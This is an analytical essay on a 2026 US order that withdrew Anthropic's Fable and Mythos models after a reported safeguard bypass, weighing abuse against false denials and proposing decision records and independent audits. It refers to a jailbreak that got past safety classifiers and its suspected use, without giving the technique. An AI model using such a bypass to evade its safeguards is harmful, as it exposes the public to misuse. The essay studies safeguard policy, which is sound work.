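Anthropic's comparison was the strongest public evidence on either side. Anthropic found that other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws and reproduce the one exploit. For the behavior in the report, m was therefore close to 100 percent, and blocking that behavior would have prevented very little. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

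But the government may have been worried about what else the bypass could make the model do. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't the same kind of threat because they fell below the level Mythos had set. If the technique also worked on tasks that only Mythos could do, comparing models on easy tasks would not reveal the danger. Finding out required trying the technique on harder tasks. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement gives no results from such a test.

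A search of the logs could also have found some uses of the bypass, but it couldn't have ruled out others. Nolan relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used it, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic was keeping Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and the model had been public for only three days.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out. According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said the order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required.

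#### Was a full withdrawal justified?

A withdrawal blocks every harmful request and every legitimate one, so r and f are both 100 percent. With the illustrative values for p and m, abuse would have to be about 2,000 times as harmful as a false denial to justify a withdrawal. If the alternative is to keep the classifier in the example, the ratio rises to about 19,600, because a withdrawal prevents another 50 harmful requests per million and denies another 979,020 legitimate ones. Anthropic's customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, which made each denial less harmful. A large enough H could still justify the order, but neither side published an estimate.

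Much of the harm fell on people with no part in the dispute. Nolan quotes a member of Parliament who said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The law firm also notes that the Commerce Department had previously held that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

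The withdrawal may also have made future blocks less effective. Fortune (2026) reported that many more American companies were discussing open models afterwards. Companies that set one up will find it easier to switch the next time a hosted model denies a request.

#### How the model came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained the stricter cybersecurity classifier described earlier. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, had judged Anthropic's first changes insufficient. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true if the agencies wanted even stronger safeguards, but neither agency's test results are public.

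On June 26, the government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Amazon's AWS also endorsed the fix. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog wrote that the company's testers had worked with Anthropic on the safeguards, and that Fable did not give adversaries significant new security capabilities.

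If Anthropic's comparison was right, the new classifier did little to hinder attackers, and its main benefit was getting Fable back online.

The conditions for another withdrawal are vague. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. On June 18, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties had asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, and had asked whether other models had the same capability and what criteria would restore access.

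Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Two days before the order, Amodei had written that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that such a power needs a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts.

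#### The trouble with comparing models

Comparisons like Anthropic's can also justify too much access. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models. Each can correctly say that refusing a request would prevent no harm, because the user would go to one of the other two. If all three refused, they might prevent most of the harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several AI companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

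After Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that depends on the same kind of comparison. The scale starts with how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that takes them no further gets the lowest rating without further scoring. This is reasonable for a single finding, but regulators should also ask what would happen if every provider blocked the behavior, particularly when no open-weight model can do it yet.

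### A one-page decision record

A short written record would make these decisions easier to check and reverse. In the invented example below, a provider is deciding whether to block malware analysis for unverified business customers.

| Field | Best estimate or decision | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Business customers without verification who ask for malware analysis | |
| Harmful share (p) | 0.1% | 0.05–0.25% |
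| Harmful requests a block would stop (r) | 85% | 80–90% |
| Blocked abuse that would succeed elsewhere (m) | 75% | 60–90% |
| False-denial rate (f) | 2% | 1.5–3% |
| H ÷ D needed to justify a block | 94 | 17–750 |
| Estimated H ÷ D | 30 | 10–100 |
| Action | Answer the requests, keep full logs and ban repeat abusers | |
| Decision owner | Head of safeguards | |
| Review date | March 1, 2027, or the release of a new model | |
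| Result that would reverse the decision | Harmful share above 0.3% in two monthly samples in a row | |

The best estimates favor answering the requests, but the ranges overlap, so the decision could be wrong. Under the rule, the decision would reverse if the harmful share rose above about 0.3 percent, because the ratio needed to justify refusal would then fall to about 31, almost exactly the estimated value of H ÷ D. A monthly sample of 20,000 requests would contain about 20 harmful ones at the current share and 60 at 0.3 percent, which is enough to distinguish the two shares if the reviewers label requests reliably.

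Writing down the reversal condition in advance makes it harder to change the standard later. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for major actions, and that it wasn't clear who had the final decision. No framework scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk the company would accept.

Anthropic's latest access decision has some parts of such a record. The company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with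 our safety and security progress by January." That gives the decision a review date and an owner, but an outsider couldn't tell in January whether Anthropic had met the condition.

### Who would supply the evidence

| Party | What it could supply | Why its evidence isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Classifier tests, capability comparisons, appeals, and abuse grouped by actor | It can't read all cloud traffic, and it profits from favorable results |
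| Cloud platform | Logs and abuse counts for traffic it processes, billing and identity links, and signs of switching between models | It sees only its own customers, and may sell competing models |
| Outside auditor | Blind relabeling of requests, planted tests, and repeats of the developer's experiments | It depends on the others for access |

A cloud platform that hosts several developers' models could be particularly useful for estimating m, because it could check whether customers blocked on one model send similar work to another. It could report totals to the developer without handing over prompts. The platform would need to keep records for both models, though, and AWS currently keeps nothing that customers send to some older Claude models.

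The auditor's most important job would be to check the figures that decide the outcome. To check a false-denial rate of 2 percent, it could submit 2,000 requests it knows are legitimate. The result would be accurate to about 0.6 percentage points, which puts the break-even ratio in the first example between roughly 31 and 58. That is precise enough if H is thought to be 100 times D, but if H is thought to be 40 times D, which is within that range, the auditor needs a larger sample.

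Auditors can't do this from published material alone. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because those results depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and evaluators inside AI companies who have "employee-like access".

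No one in the Fable dispute was clearly independent. Amazon sells access to Claude and is a major investor in Anthropic. Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. An auditor controlled by neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could have tested the bypass on harder tasks and published a summary without describing the technique.
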